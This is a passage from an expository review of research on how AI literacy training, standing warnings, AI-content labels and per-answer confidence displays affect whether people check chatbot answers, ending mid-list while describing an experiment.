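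Blanchard and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in all three tasks, but its results are narrower. People who saw the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, probably because people were already about 90% accurate on those on their own. The descriptions did not lead to significantly higher overall accuracy than the AI's answers alone in any of the tasks.

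The descriptions helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without any AI, apparently because they accepted mistakes they could have avoided by looking at the picture themselves. People who also saw the descriptions did not have this problem. As in the French workshop, ratings did not reflect the improvement. The descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

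The simulated AI also shows why a specific pattern can be worth more than a general caution. It made eight errors in 30 answers, seven of them in the ten difficult items. Suppose that a user has time to check ten answers. If she knows only that any answer may be wrong, she might choose ten at random, which would include an average of

10 × 8 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.7

errors. If she knows the pattern, she can check the ten difficult items and cover seven of the eight errors.

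She also learns which checks she can skip. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was worth making whenever the chance of error was above 12.5%. If she knew only the average error rate of 27%, she would check all 30 answers, which would take an hour and a half. Knowing the pattern, she would put the chance of error at 70% for the 10 difficult items and 5% for the rest, so she would check only the difficult ones and finish in half an hour. A general warning gives her no reason to accept the other 20 answers, and may lead her to reject good ones, as the Estonian students did.

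A description also has to help people decide what to do. In the hotel task, each review was either genuine or fake, and the AI was right about only one in five of the reviews with many exclamation marks. A participant who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right four times out of five. But participants who saw the 20% figure next to each of these reviews did no better on them than those who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues think the participants didn't know whether to override the AI. With the woodpeckers, the description named the two species that the AI confused, and participants could compare the picture with what they knew of both.

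In 2021, Chiang and Yin tested a more targeted warning, a short text telling people that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data. Puppart and Aru report that it significantly reduced overreliance. The text was about as brief as the Estonian one, but it named a condition under which the AI would do worse. That may be why it worked better, though the tools and tasks were also different. Chiang and Yin's next study, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), was about teaching the public how machine learning works. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites it as evidence that AI literacy helps shape people's trust in AI and reliance on it.

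### Lessons in prompting

Many AI courses focus on how to write a good prompt. Dell'Acqua and colleagues included such a lesson in an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School.

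Another task was a case about brand strategy that GPT-4 handled badly. The consultants had to use interview comments and financial data to recommend a course of action and justify it. Without AI, 84.5% gave the correct recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4. Consultants who used GPT-4 after training, in the form of an overview of prompting, did worst, at 60%.

Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people on this task would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". That could explain why GPT-4 lowered accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the overview seems to have lowered it further. Perhaps the overview made GPT-4 seem more capable than it was, or helped the consultants get more convincing arguments for a wrong recommendation.

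The French workshop also taught prompting, and its pupils did slightly better than the control group. One likely reason is that a more complete prompt solved the problem the researchers had created. There is no reason to think it would have solved the consultants' problem, which was that they couldn't easily tell that GPT-4 was unsuited to the task. The French pupils had also practiced judging the chatbot's answers.

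In *Confidence Without Comprehension* (2025), Hillhouse argues that libraries should make a similar change. Much current teaching covers how to write prompts, cite AI output and choose between tools, but Hillhouse would rather teach students to recognize when an answer needs scrutiny. In the suggested exercises, students compare AI summaries with the original sources, or record how they evaluated and revised an answer. Hillhouse presents no data, but the consultants' results are a good reason not to teach prompting on its own.

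### AI literacy and overconfidence

People who know more about AI may also overrate their ability to catch its mistakes. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) examines how well people can identify AI-generated videos and how well they think they can. It distinguishes three forms of overconfidence: overestimation (thinking you scored higher than you did), overplacement (thinking you ranked higher among other people than you did), and overprecision (being too certain of your answers).

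People who reported higher AI literacy performed better but also overrated themselves more on all three measures. An increase of one standard deviation in literacy was associated with 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations more overconfidence. People who used generative AI more were also more overconfident, though this link was weaker, at 0.11 to 0.16.

Part of the link between AI literacy and overconfidence may arise because people rated their own literacy, and those who overrate their knowledge of AI will probably overrate their performance too. The correlation also doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. The Estonian students who read the long text were no more confident in their answers than the others, averaging 3.58 on a five-point scale compared with 3.67.

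Using AI may distort people's view of how well they are doing. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* covers research by Fernandes and colleagues on this problem. Someone whose work improves with a tool has good reason to feel more capable, but she may then underestimate the chance that a particular answer is wrong. She could get better at recognizing errors and still catch fewer of them because she checks less often.

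### Tutorials and onboarding screens

Most people will never attend a workshop on AI, but a new AI product could show every user a short lesson on its first screen. Blanchard and colleagues point out that studies in real settings are rare, so it is hard to predict whether such a lesson would change what people check.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan tried tutorials for the hotel-review task. Participants learned about features of fake and genuine reviews before judging reviews. They found the tutorial useful, but had trouble understanding why certain words were signs of a fake. In one experiment, guidelines and a statement of the AI's accuracy did not significantly increase people's trust in its predictions. People did trust its correct predictions more than its incorrect ones.

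Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a product could show descriptions of its weak spots only during training or the first few uses. Their results give this some support. On the bird and satellite tasks, people who saw the descriptions were more accurate from the start, while those who saw only the AI's answers took time to notice where it failed. By the end of the satellite task, the people with descriptions were no more accurate than those who had worked without AI. The descriptions might therefore be most useful before people have much practice with a tool. But this analysis was exploratory, and participants saw each description next to the item it concerned, whereas someone who reads a warning about election dates on the day she installs a chatbot may have to remember it months later.

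Most people would struggle to use a statement of overall accuracy on an onboarding screen. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used test for language models, would mean to an ordinary user. It suggests that AI literacy efforts could include simple reports on how a model is likely to behave. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures and tell people what they can do about them. A chatbot for voters might say that it often gets registration deadlines wrong and link to each state's official calendar.

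### When the lesson goes out of date

Descriptions of specific failures are probably the most useful part of the training, but they go out of date the fastest. GPT-4o produced the wrong answers in the Estonian experiment in 2024, and newer models solve similar logic puzzles much more reliably. A student who learned then that chatbots are bad at logic puzzles would now reject many correct answers.

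Teaching people where to check an AI's answers is safer than teaching them what to conclude, because an outdated rule can do a lot of harm. In the hotel review example, a user might learn to choose the opposite of the AI's answer whenever a review has more than three exclamation marks. While the AI is right on 20% of these reviews, she is right on 80%. If an update raises the AI's accuracy on them to 95%, hers falls to 5%. A user who had only learned to check these reviews would lose some time but would still get most of them right.

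An update can also create weaknesses that people haven't been taught to look for. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which engineers described fixing one fault and then finding that the model had started to fail in unrelated ways. Users may keep checking the answers that used to be wrong and accept the new mistakes.

Explanations of how a system works stay accurate longer, but they also go out of date. Someone who learned that a chatbot answers only from its training would expect it to be unable to answer questions about this week's news. Many chatbots now search the web, so they can answer them but may also repeat an error from a page they found. The habit of looking for an independent source needs less revision, because it doesn't depend on how the chatbot produced its answer.

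Cabrera and colleagues propose that developers repeat their tests after each update and give users new descriptions with the new model. A company can do this because it knows when the model has changed and can test it on thousands of examples. A librarian who teaches a class about the same chatbot must first find out that it has changed, then check by hand which of last year's warnings are still true.

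## Warnings and AI labels

A company can print the same warning under every chatbot answer instead of testing the chatbot after each update. ChatGPT's standard warning is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This will be true as long as chatbots make mistakes, but the same warning appears under a small district's registration deadline and the date of the French Revolution, so it doesn't help readers judge which answer is more likely to be wrong.

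People also see two other kinds of notice online, which give them different information.

| Notice | What the user learns | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A standing warning, such as ChatGPT's | The tool sometimes gives wrong answers | Which answers are wrong |
| An AI label, such as "AI-generated" on a picture | How someone made the content | Whether the content is true |
| A source rating, such as a score for a news site | How reliable the publisher has been | Whether this article is right |

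A standing warning can make users think an answer is more likely to be wrong, but it does so equally for every answer. It could help a lawyer who has never heard of invented citations, but it can do little for people who already know that chatbots make mistakes, and most people do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% said it never does.

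The respondents also marked words they liked or disliked in sample notices. About 1.5 people liked "AI can make mistakes" for every one who disliked it, compared with four for "Verify the results". Some respondents wanted to know which kinds of answer are more reliable and how to check them quickly. Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and give clear advice on checking. This is sensible, but the survey measured which wording people like and did not test whether it makes them check.

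### A disclaimer and two alternatives

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate interventions. Its 400 American participants each answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They first answered without help, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and assigned it at random, so about half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

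The control group saw GPT-4o's advice unchanged. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had generated with the lowest confidence. The fourth group got advice that implied an answer without stating it. The advice about the jars, for example, went through the calculation but left the last step to the reader.

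The researchers counted only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the person had relied on it. For the jars, they counted advice as wrong if it was no better than the person's own estimate. They defined accepting advice in several ways, and the table uses the middle definition, moving more than halfway toward the advice.

| | Logic: wrong advice accepted | Logic: right advice rejected | Jars: wrong advice accepted | Jars: right advice rejected |
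|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implied answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. Underreliance rose in both groups, but not significantly. Only the disclaimer lowered both rates. Neither drop was significant by itself, but Bo and colleagues also found that the disclaimer group accepted right advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.04).

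That is fairly weak evidence for disclaimers. The researchers tested this ratio 12 times, across both tasks and different definitions of reliance, and this was the only significant result. Even if none of the interventions worked, about one test in 20 would come out significant by chance. In the jar task, the disclaimer group rejected more correct advice than the control group. No intervention significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. After seeing the advice, participants got 46.1% of the logic questions right, slightly fewer than if they had copied all of it.

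The results also depend on how often the advice is wrong, and it was wrong far more often in this experiment than it is with current chatbots. Suppose the advice is right in 90% of the cases where it differs from the user's own answer, and people accept and reject it at the same rates as on the logic questions. The control group would then make the right decision 0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 44% ≈ 64% of the time, compared with 70% for the disclaimer group, 59% for the implied-answer group and 53% for the highlighting group. These figures show that an intervention that makes people warier can become harmful as the tool improves. They are not predictions, because people would probably trust a more accurate tool more.

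The participants also rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. On the logic questions, across all groups, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly. When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting. The disclaimer did better, in that people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. On the jars, only the implied-answer group became more confident after right decisions than after wrong ones. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

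The disclaimer reminded people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. Any benefit must therefore have come from people thinking again about the question. The experiment can't show whether a disclaimer leads people to look things up.

### Tests of the standard ChatGPT warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning in ChatGPT's own wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three patients whose symptoms fitted two diagnoses. The researchers then presented an argument for the diagnosis the student had not chosen and attributed it to ChatGPT. Half of the students saw the warning displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

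The study's title is a little too strong. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of changing a diagnosis. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people give advice in the average experiment, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students' trust was already too low for a warning to reduce it much. Both diagnoses were plausible by design, so changing one wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the experiment therefore measured reliance but not overreliance.

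*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings about misleading AI-generated text. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read one of two articles. One was a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The other was about a radio host. Some readers of the misleading article saw the standard ChatGPT warning after it. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reflect human biases and produce false claims. Everyone then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how far they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics.

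The standard warning had no significant effect on either rating. The longer passage reduced trust in AI but not the article's influence on what people thought about economics. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers had become warier but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. If so, like the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits, they knew that something might be wrong but not what it was.

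The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article with invented experts and statistics. This time the passage about AI included a specific warning about invented evidence. It again lowered trust in AI, but the drop in the article's influence was not significant (p = 0.07). Another group read a short correction after the article, with a summary of the main criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence. People who got both the warning and the correction held views not significantly different from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

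The correction wasn't significantly better than the warning in a direct comparison, but the experiment suggests that a general warning can make a later correction more effective. Chatbot users seldom get a correction, because somebody would first have to find the error in that particular answer.

### Self-reports about disclaimers

Medical disclaimers usually tell people to see a doctor. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people about 15 short chatbot conversations on problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The disclaimers differed in wording, and the researchers didn't vary them independently of the advice's accuracy and tone, so it is hard to know what caused the differences. The advice's accuracy had a much clearer effect on trust, although 36% of participants thought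 one inaccurate answer about a headache was accurate.

An August 2026 study, *The Transparency Trap* by Todkar, goes further and argues that disclaimers can make people overconfident. Its evidence is 378 ratings from 52 people, most of them men and most with a master's degree. Each person read about ten short passages on finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted the passage and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, but Todkar did not record whether they had read the disclaimer or checked anything.

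The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to its reported influence. People rated this influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, almost as high as the 3.26 they gave the banner. They can't have been reporting the effect of something they hadn't seen, so the ratings are very weak evidence about disclaimers. Some participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. That effect may be real, but there were too few comments to tell how common it is.

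### Habituation

People stop noticing a signal that they see repeatedly without anything happening, which psychologists call habituation. In the terms of prominence-interpretation theory, a familiar warning loses its prominence, so its meaning no longer matters. A chatbot's standing warning is especially prone to this. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 answers right and its user discovers one in five of the errors. She will see the warning 100 times and find one mistake, so the other 99 warnings will seem like false alarms to her.

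Todkar takes the banner's low ratings as a sign of habituation, but the study didn't follow people over time. The other experiments were too short to measure habituation. Kıyak's students judged three cases and Bo's participants answered four questions, so Bo and colleagues found their modest benefit before people had much time to get used to the disclaimer. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, or when they appear only where errors are more common. The second suggestion requires knowing where errors are likely, as does training that describes specific failures.

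### Labels on AI content

An "AI-generated" label describes where content came from, but readers often treat it as a sign of quality, sometimes good and sometimes bad. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. Every student saw six replies by AI bots to social media posts and six news posts with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, one saw simple labels, and one saw more detailed labels, such as a caution to examine the pictures carefully. The researchers tracked the students' eye movements and analyzed 54 valid questionnaires.

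Simple labels increased students' trust in the bots and their willingness to talk to them, but reduced their trust in the news posts. Detailed labels made students less willing to share the news. The study averaged fewer than 20 usable questionnaires per group and measured many outcomes, so the individual results are uncertain. But the contrast between bots and news makes sense, because a teenager chatting about her feelings may appreciate knowing that she is talking to a bot, while someone reading about a wildfire wants an actual photograph of the fire.

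Students who saw simple labels also looked at the news posts longer, for an average of 2.8 seconds compared with 2.5 without labels. Chen and colleagues take students' attention to the text as a sign of fact-checking awareness. It may be, but reading a post carefully isn't the same as verifying it, and the STAIRS lawyers had also read their documents carefully.

Larger experiments have mostly measured belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most earlier work. People considered an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label's other effects were limited. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether labels lower credibility. In both of Spearing's experiments, readers found the misleading article about equally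 persuasive whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

Some readers may take a label to mean more than it does. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Altay and Gilardi linked people's skepticism about AI-labeled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. The paper also contrasts labels about how content was made with labels warning that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI did little to change whether people intended to engage with those posts.

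In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 Americans and Europeans. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half had six posts with AI-generated pictures and six with human-made ones. A control group saw no labels, one group saw labels on all the AI pictures, and another saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

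The researchers had considered three possibilities. Labels might make people think harder about every post, or only about the labeled posts. Either way, people should judge both true and false claims better. Or people might simply treat a label as a sign that the claim was false, which would make them better at judging false claims with AI pictures and worse at judging true ones.

The results mostly fitted this last possibility. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than the control group. That difference was tiny and barely statistically significant, so it doesn't show that labels do serious harm. But even though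 the participants knew their task was to identify false claims, the labels didn't help them do it.

### The implied truth effect

The extra belief in false claims with human-made pictures resembles a known side effect of misinformation warnings, which researchers call the implied truth effect. When some posts carry a warning, people believe the others more, as if someone had checked them. Explaining the labeling policy doesn't remove the effect, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

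When fact-checkers apply the labels, readers' extra belief in unlabeled posts is partly justified. Suppose that 20 of 100 posts are false and that fact-checkers label ten of the false ones. Ten of the remaining 90 posts are false, so the chance that an unlabeled post is false has dropped from 20% to 11%. Readers can reasonably trust unlabeled posts a little more, as long as they don't assume that all of them have passed a check.

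The absence of an AI label may be no reason at all to trust a post more. Suppose that 20 of 100 posts are false, and that a quarter of the true posts and a quarter of the false ones have AI pictures. Labeling those pictures leaves 60 true posts and 15 false ones without labels, so the chance that an unlabeled post is false is still 20%. If AI pictures are more common on false posts, a missing label is some evidence that a post is true, but Höltervennhoff's participants saw equal numbers of AI pictures on true and false posts and had no reason to trust the unlabeled ones more.

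A standing warning appears under every answer, so it avoids this side effect but can't help users tell which answers are riskier. If a chatbot showed warnings only on risky answers, users would know better which ones to check, but they might check the others even less.

### Ratings for news sites

Ratings of news sites are the closest precedent on the web for telling people in advance which information to doubt. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), Aslett and colleagues tested NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts reliability ratings beside links in search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 Americans and analyzed the browsing records of 968 people. After about three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. The ratings also did not reduce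 belief in false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who had read the most misinformation showed signs of improvement.

This is stronger evidence about behavior than the disclaimer experiments, because the researchers could see which sites people visited at home. It doesn't show that people ignore reputation. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* cites experiments in which people judged news more truthful when it came from a reputable source, and were less influenced by a source after learning of its conflict of interest. A rating can only change what people read if they would otherwise have visited an unreliable site, and most people seldom do. That may be why the heaviest readers of misinformation seemed to benefit most.

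### Legal duties and the case for warnings

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now makes some notices compulsory. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect where it came from. Organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, and so must those that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest. Such text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, Montti (2026) counts four ways publishers may avoid having to label content.

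These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives December 2 as the start of the duty to mark AI output. The later date appears to be the end of a grace period for systems already on the market in August. Article 50 is about the origin of content. It doesn't require a chatbot to warn users that its answers may be wrong, or to show how often they are wrong.

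There is still a good case for displaying a warning. People have a right to know that a product can fail, including the minority who don't know it yet, and a line of text is very little burden. Bo's participants spent little extra time on advice with a disclaimer, whereas the other two interventions slowed them down considerably. A warning that takes so little time would be worthwhile even if it led to only a few more checks, provided that it didn't also lead people to reject many good answers. The experiments are too small to rule out a benefit of that size.

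The case for a warning is weaker if a company uses it instead of making answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organizations that post disclaimers often also advertise their chatbots as reliable, which may cancel out the warning. They also doubt that disclosure gives a company much legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the customer could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website.

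## Confidence and uncertainty displays

A confidence display gives a separate score for each answer, reasoning step or word, so unlike a standing warning, it can differ from one answer to the next. A chatbot could put "95% confident" under the date of the French Revolution and "60% confident" under a small district's registration deadline. These scores are useful only if they are lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong, and if people respond to a low score by checking.

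### Where the score comes from

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in three main ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Programmers usually work with the logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a certain token and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used these logarithms to shade the doubtful words in a chatbot's medical answers. They calculated each word's score as

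uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose the model writes the name of a drug in two parts, with log probabilities of −0.1 and −0.7, or probabilities of about 90% and 50%. The log probabilities average −0.4, and exp(−0.4) is 0.67, so the word's uncertainty is 33%. Multiplying the probabilities would give the whole word a probability of only 45%, and it would make longer words look more doubtful just because they have more parts, which averaging avoids.

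A token's probability shows how likely the model was to choose that wording, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model choosing between "start" and "begin" may give each about 50%, although the sentence is equally true with either. It may give almost 100% to a false date that appears all over the web. Many companies also withhold these probabilities from outsiders, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

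The second way is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number when it answers, which works with any chatbot. Companies tune most chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and this can make the token probabilities less reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that asking may then give better numbers than the token probabilities, but that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiments, models had an internal signal that was a good guide to whether their answers were right, but their stated confidence followed a different, almost unrelated signal.

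The third way is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), the score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so if seven out of ten answers give the same date, the score is 70%. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also score 100%. Developers can combine methods too, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a hybrid of token probabilities and repeated answers.

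*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, and 16 of them need access to the model's internals, so someone outside the company has fewer options.

### Why a poorly calibrated score misleads

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions. As questions got harder, their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, so the scores were most inflated on the hardest questions, where users most needed a warning. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated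 their chance of being right to within a year. Their estimates averaged 34%, while the true chance was under 10%.

Newer models differ a lot from one another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had several of them read values from charts and tables and state their confidence.

| | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.9% | 97.1% |
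| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Two models both had an average confidence score of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol made errors 3% of the time and the other model 16%, so a user who switches chatbots can't rely on what she learned about the old one's scores. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence may not match its accuracy so closely on other tasks. It answered 83% of harder questions about financial documents correctly, even though it was given only the relevant files. Sánchez writes that on such questions a model gives the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

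ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score. This takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it, and averages the results over all questions, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19

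Five of the models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.10, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident.

Confidence scores that are too high overall can still be lower for wrong answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then state its chance for each. The estimates were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled.

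A user could decide which answers to check from scores like these if she knew how often answers with each score were right. Suppose a chatbot marks some answers 99% and others 90%, but is right on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was worth making when the chance of error was above 12.5%. If she takes the scores at face value, she will put the chance of error at 1% or 10% and check nothing. If she knows that answers marked 90% are wrong 40% of the time, she will check all of those.

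Most people don't notice when an AI tool overstates its confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People who saw the inflated 80% scores accepted wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those who saw accurate scores. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores noticed that the AI was overconfident.

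Li and colleagues then gave another 126 people feedback on each practice answer and told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three quarters of those with the overconfident AI now recognized that it was overconfident. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected good advice more often, so their results did not improve significantly.

### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

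Villavicencio and colleagues recorded whether people checked the AI's answers, which few experiments on these displays do. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, and nearly all had a degree. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could click on links in the answers or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

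The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays of the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw doubtful words shaded in red and could hover over any word for its exact score.

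| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading the doubtful words significantly increased agreement with the AI. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading didn't help people tell them apart. Perhaps shading a few words red made the rest of the answer look trustworthy, as in the implied truth effect. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, while others called it "visual noise".

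The diagram of reasoning steps instead reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for the diagram group, 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. But people's own accounts also suggest that they checked less. They said they had relied on the AI for 74% of questions, compared with 68% without a display, and one explained that the tool had already summarized the key information. Yet they agreed with the AI no more often than people with no display, and they were less confident in their final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as an internal check in place of an external one.

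The checks people did make with a display were better targeted at wrong answers. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. People who saw a single score also reported searching more often when the AI was wrong (51%, compared with 40% when it was right). Without a display, neither kind of checking differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

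No display significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. The model's confidence scores were often too high, and the researchers deliberately left them that way because real confidence scores often are too. The questions were also hard to settle by searching. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

The experiment doesn't show that the level of detail caused these differences. The word scores came from token probabilities and the other scores from asking the model, and each display looked different. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, and those arguments alone might have reassured people. Other experiments with highlighting have had mixed results too. The color code in Spatharioti's study helped people find errors. The highlighting in Bo's study reduced overreliance but may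 have led people to reject good advice.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Some of Villavicencio's participants complained that they didn't understand how the model arrived at its scores. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about designs that included scores of 85% and 30%. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confidence" in different ways, each of which gives the user a reason to do something different.

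| What "85% confident" might mean to the user | What the user might then do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would matter |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from its source | Check whether the source is reliable |
| The chatbot has already verified the answer | Nothing |

One interviewee said that if the chatbot was very confident, it must have double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Another used the score to decide how much research to do himself. Several switched between interpretations of the score during the interview, as Degachi's participants had when explaining how chatbots work. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact, although some objected that a percentage doesn't show how it was calculated.

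Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The researchers compared six conditions:

- no indicator
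- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
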